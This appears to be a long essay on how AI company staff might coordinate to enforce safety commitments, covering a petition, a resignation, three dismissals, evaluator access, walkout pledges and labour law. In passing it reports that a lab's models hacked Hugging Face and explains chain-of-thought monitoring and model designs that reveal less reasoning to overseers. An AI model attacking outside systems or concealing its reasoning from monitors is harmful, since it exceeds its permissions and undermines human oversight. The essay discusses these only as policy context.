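The signatories worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They didn't ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

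The petition had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. It gained only 62 more in the next two months, although the news about AI became much more alarming in that time.

Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI also endorsed the petition's aim as a company, in a statement reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

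An employee therefore risked very little by signing. The petition accused no employer of anything, only the government would have to act on it, and some of the signatories' own bosses had signed too. In the formula for the belief threshold, both c and p were close to zero. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous, according to an unofficial copy of the first day's list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

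Signing was so easy that the list is weak evidence of who would join a real challenge. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. If 10% of a company's staff signed but only a fifth of those would risk their jobs over a broken commitment, an employee who counted every signatory as an ally would expect five times as many allies as she had.

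The signatories had good reason to go to the government. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. If each company does better by racing, regardless of what its rivals do, it doesn't help much for staff to learn that people at other companies are also worried. Someone has to be able to check that every company has slowed down.

But OpenAI had its own commitment that staff could have asked about. A week before the petition, it had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policies, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack crossed it. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, but he didn't say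 that the pledge required this. Asking OpenAI in a petition whether the attack had crossed that threshold would have been a much better test of whether staff can enforce a commitment.

### A resignation and two promises

On 7 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote in a public post that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had persuaded themselves to race on the grounds that no rival would be as careful.

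Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two senior colleagues publicly backed the departing researcher without leaving themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Colleagues could learn more from each of these posts than from a signature on the petition, because the two men were confirming some of what a departing critic had said, though Marks wrote about AI developers in general. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished either of them.

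On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators are employed by independent organisations but work inside the company, with roughly the same access as its staff. This new safety commitment was especially useful because evaluators with that access can tell whether a company is keeping its other promises.

Coxon's resignation probably helped to produce it, since the resignation came only five days earlier and had drawn a great deal of attention. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, had already alarmed the public in August with its report on the Hugging Face attack.

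By their own account, researchers had already won other changes. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they pushed OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A company spokesperson attributed OpenAI's positions to how quickly its technology was advancing.

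Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. That seems plausible given that the best researchers receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. However, none of these concessions required OpenAI to delay a product.

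### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

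Korbak and Balesni had also been trying to preserve a way to monitor models. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, which might make it more capable but would leave less for people to read. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. If it had succeeded, employees at several companies would have had the same commitment to defend.

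On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

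The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, and only verbally.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had authorisation, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
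| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Balesni wrote that he thought OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (NDTV, *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*).

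The dismissed employees published their letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the committee that can halt a release under the company's 2025 agreement with California. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, but they didn't ask for their jobs back.

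OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that their investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026). In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, OpenAI went further and said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

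According to the Wall Street Journal, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not saying more. The researchers can't easily show what was in messages that have disappeared, though Korbak calls using disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

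The blog Astral Codex Ten states that the accusations "now seem to be false", but gives no evidence that would settle the matter. In 2024, documents cast doubt on what OpenAI's executives had first said about the exit agreements. That is a reason not to take the company's word for it, but it isn't evidence about these three people.

### How their colleagues responded

Wang warned that others would follow "unless the employees take a stand now". As of December 2026, there is no public record of a petition, a walkout or a group of resignations by OpenAI staff over the dismissals. In October, Mowshowitz noticed that people at OpenAI had offered no comment. Several former employees did speak up, including Pamela Mishkin, who wrote that the dismissals would have "a chilling effect on any employee dissent".

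Some staff were still worried about AI despite the silence. In November more than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Some researchers wanted to pause training, but they argued inside their companies or spoke to reporters anonymously.

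In some ways this should have been an easy case for collective action. Everyone at OpenAI learned of the dismissals at about the same time, and if Levin is right about multilateral contracts, workers who see a firm mistreat a colleague have reason to fear for themselves. But they first have to agree that the firm mistreated her. OpenAI referred to a further breach that it wouldn't describe, so most employees couldn't judge whether the company had treated her unfairly. Some may also have known more than outsiders and found the company's case convincing.

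In November 2023 staff turned on the board partly because its accusation against Altman was so vague. This time management's accusation was also vague, but staff did not visibly revolt. Altman's dismissal had endangered a share sale and possibly the company itself, whereas the loss of three safety researchers threatened neither. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, so employees with equity had a lot to lose from another crisis.

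### What the dismissals did to the belief threshold

Events in October cast doubt on the idea that a company would rather sideline a dissenter than create "a safety martyr" by firing one. A commenter on the forum post *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* had made that guess in September.

An employee considering a challenge can't tell why OpenAI dismissed the three. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that she loses 10 points from a breach and 2 from challenging it, and that she would lose another 20 if dismissed. She thinks a failed challenge carries a 10% chance of dismissal if OpenAI's account is true, and a 60% chance if OpenAI used the leak investigation as a pretext.

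| How likely she thinks a pretext is | Chance of dismissal if the challenge fails | p | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 35% | 7 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 60% | 12 | 0.64 |

Even a 20% suspicion therefore raises her threshold by a tenth. It will probably also lower q, the chance she gives to others joining, because she expects her colleagues to share the suspicion. If q falls from 50% to 40%, she goes from willing to unwilling. These effects don't depend on what OpenAI's managers intended.

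Someone who believes OpenAI completely may still become more cautious, because she doesn't know which rule the three broke. They wrote in their letter that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." If ordinary contact with an outside evaluator might lead to dismissal, that risk belongs in c as well as p, because it remains even if the challenge succeeds. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but one would expect them to be afraid.

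The phone checks also give OpenAI's staff reason to be careful about organising in private chats, since they now know that investigators may ask to see them. In Cason and Mui's first experiment, leaders used the messages they could read to choose their victims. Clear written rules on outside contacts would undo some of the damage from the checks, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing the three dismissed employees.

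### Whether OpenAI kept the evaluator promise

In October, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic's employees may share most information with them, but not model designs, which Anthropic thinks are too likely to leak. This exception covers the subject of the dispute at OpenAI.

OpenAI ran a trial from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman made his promise. METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and let them use only its own devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive passages,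 and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House accord of 29 September and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still do what Altman said. By late November OpenAI had partly kept the promise and had not, as feared, used the dismissals to end its work with METR.

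How much evaluators help staff coordinate depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say. If a company can cut a finding and forbid the evaluator to mention the cut, employees who read a clean summary can't tell whether the company passed. They would learn much more if the evaluator could announce that it had found a serious problem but couldn't publish the details.

### A pledge to walk out together

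A proposal from May 2026 tries to remove the risk of acting alone. Each researcher would pledge to stop advancing AI for at least K months if N people at every frontier company made the same pledge. Signatories could go on holiday, take unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, using labels such as "Org. A" instead of company names.

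Suppose there are three companies, N is 100 and K is three months.

| Company | Signed by June | Signed by September | Would stop work if 40% backed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 260 | 156 |
| B | 130 | 150 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 60 |

In June nobody stops work, because company C is 40 people short of the required 100. In September C reaches 100, and all 510 signatories are supposed to stop.

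The condition makes signing much easier. Suppose a researcher loses 4 points by stopping work and values a joint halt at 10. Without a pledge, she should stop only if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that enough others will stop. She can sign the conditional pledge however unlikely she thinks that is, because she has to stop only if enough others have signed too.

Her problem returns once the pledge takes effect. If 509 other people are about to walk out, her absence will make little difference, and her employer may offer her a large bonus to stay. Nobody can make her keep her word, so the pledge has the same weakness as the safety commitments it is meant to strengthen. If 40% of the signatories back out, companies B and C both fall below 100, and those who did stop work may go back. The organisers could allow for this by setting N at 167, since 60% of 167 is just over 100, but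 they would then wait longer for the last company to reach N. They could also publish the names when the pledge takes effect, so colleagues would know who broke their word, but fewer people would sign.

Every company also has a veto. The proposal's list includes xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face pressure from their government if they signed. If the organisers left these companies out, the companies could catch up during the halt. A company three months behind would draw level after a three-month halt if it kept its pace and its rivals made no progress.

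The May pledge would halt work whether or not a company had broken a promise. A related idea, closer to enforcing a safety commitment, is for employees to sign the same agreement to resign if their company crosses a stated red line. A third party would keep the names secret and tell the company only how many people had signed. The line is hard to choose because it must be serious enough for people to give up their shares over, but the company must cross it early enough for their resignations to matter. Managers would also have a strong incentive to look for a way around the exact wording.

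### Staff organisations

Some employees would rather build a lasting organisation than wait for a trigger. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees, and argues that such an organisation could start small. Under US labour law, two employees acting together can be enough, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. They would be unusual in their industry. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organised labour.

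The blog argues that managers might benefit from staff organising. Companies have trouble making credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and a staff organisation that would investigate and protest broken promises could help executives "be taken seriously". This resembles Myerson's argument that leaders can recruit supporters by giving them the power to depose the leader.

Suppose a company promises to delay any model that fails a safety test. It would gain 5 points from releasing a model early and lose 2 from the damage to its reputation. Breaking the promise would leave it 3 points ahead, so nobody should believe the promise. Suppose also that its researchers might strike if it broke the promise, and that it would lose another 4 points if they did. If the chance of a strike is above 75%, the company does better by keeping its word. If being believed helps the company recruit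 people or win over a regulator, its chief executive may be glad that the researchers are organised.

But a staff organisation can enforce a safety promise only if its members want it kept. One that defends its members' pay very well might do nothing about a skipped safety test. A group of only safety-minded staff would be more reliable, but also smaller and easier for the company to ignore. The blog suggests starting with the automation of AI research, because it threatens researchers' own jobs as well as the public. Staff could also set a deadline for the company to give outside evaluators the access it promised. The pledge is vague, and a deadline would let all staff see whether the company had broken it.

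### What labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which roughly means two or more workers acting together over their pay or working conditions. A company may not dismiss people for belonging to such a group, talking to its other members or planning demands with them. It also may not dismiss them for striking over working conditions, although it can replace them.

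Many safety demands are unrelated to working conditions. Employees can still strike over them, but they lose their protection against dismissal. Some demands, such as whistleblower protection or more staff for a safety team, concern both safety and working conditions. Astral Codex Ten doubts that employees could gain protection by arguing that human extinction would affect their working conditions, because the law requires harm to the workplace beyond the harm to everything else. Astral Codex Ten is a blog summarising the law for organisers, and a labour board might classify these demands differently.

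A union that wins a majority in a secret ballot can make the company bargain, but the company doesn't have to agree to its terms. Such a union also has less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace. The blog's author doesn't expect AI staff to take this route.

According to the blog, the legal limits hardly matter in practice, because no company wants to fire dozens of researchers who are worth tens of millions of dollars each. That may be true of dozens, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at once without any visible trouble from their colleagues.

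Labour law probably wouldn't have saved the three. Union members can still be dismissed for breaking a genuine rule about confidential information, so the case would still have depended on why OpenAI dismissed them. A full union contract might have helped more, because such contracts often require the employer to show just cause, and an arbitrator can look at the evidence privately. OpenAI would then have had to explain the further breach to the arbitrator, even if the public never heard about it.

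### Agreements between workforces

AI companies that jointly promised not to build a certain kind of model might break antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Astral Codex Ten argues that staff could make the promise instead, because negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model that reasons internally, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups were willing to strike, neither company would have to fear that the other would get ahead.

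This would answer the most common excuse for breaking a safety commitment, but it may not be legal. The blog concedes the example may "straddle the border of legality", especially if it looked like a private deal between the two chief executives or a purely political demand. Officially recognised unions have broader exemptions, but they also face closer scrutiny of whether they stick to working conditions.

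The author would welcome borderline cases anyway, because he thinks the publicity would help and the penalties would probably be weak. Researchers with families and visas may want a lawyer's opinion first. The agreement would bind only the companies whose staff joined it, so Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

### What staff would give up

Unvested shares are the most obvious obstacle, since they may be worth millions of dollars to an employee whose company is about to go public. The listing could eventually make leaving easier, because she could sell her vested shares and live on the money. A union contract could let shares keep vesting during a strike, but only if the company agreed.

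People on work visas face a different problem. Someone with an H-1B, the most common US visa for skilled workers, generally has about 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. Some nonprofits can sponsor people outside the annual visa limit, but they would have to offer real jobs, and few could take on a hundred researchers in the same week.

Another objection is that quitting makes the company worse. A commenter on *do you work at an ai lab please quit* argued that anyone who replaced a worried employee would probably be almost as good at the work and care much less about the danger. He thought worried employees should stay until many of their colleagues were ready to demand a pause. This is a reasonable argument against resigning alone, but it is weaker against a large walkout, because a company can't quickly replace several hundred experienced researchers. Rivals whose staff kept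 working would still gain ground.

Someone who leaves also gives up her influence inside the company. Coxon showed that a resignation can still have a large effect, but he cannot resign from Anthropic again. Some people on the same forum suggest refusing harmful work until the company fires you. The employer would then have to make the difficult decision, and the employee would keep her salary and vesting shares in the meantime. After October, it is harder to assume that the employer would hesitate to fire her.

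All these plans may become less effective as AI takes over more of researchers' work. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete within about a year. That forecast may be too early, since writing code is only part of research. But if researchers are becoming easier to replace, a threat to walk out will give them less leverage each month. A conditional pledge with a high N might not get enough signatures until the companies no longer need the people who signed it.
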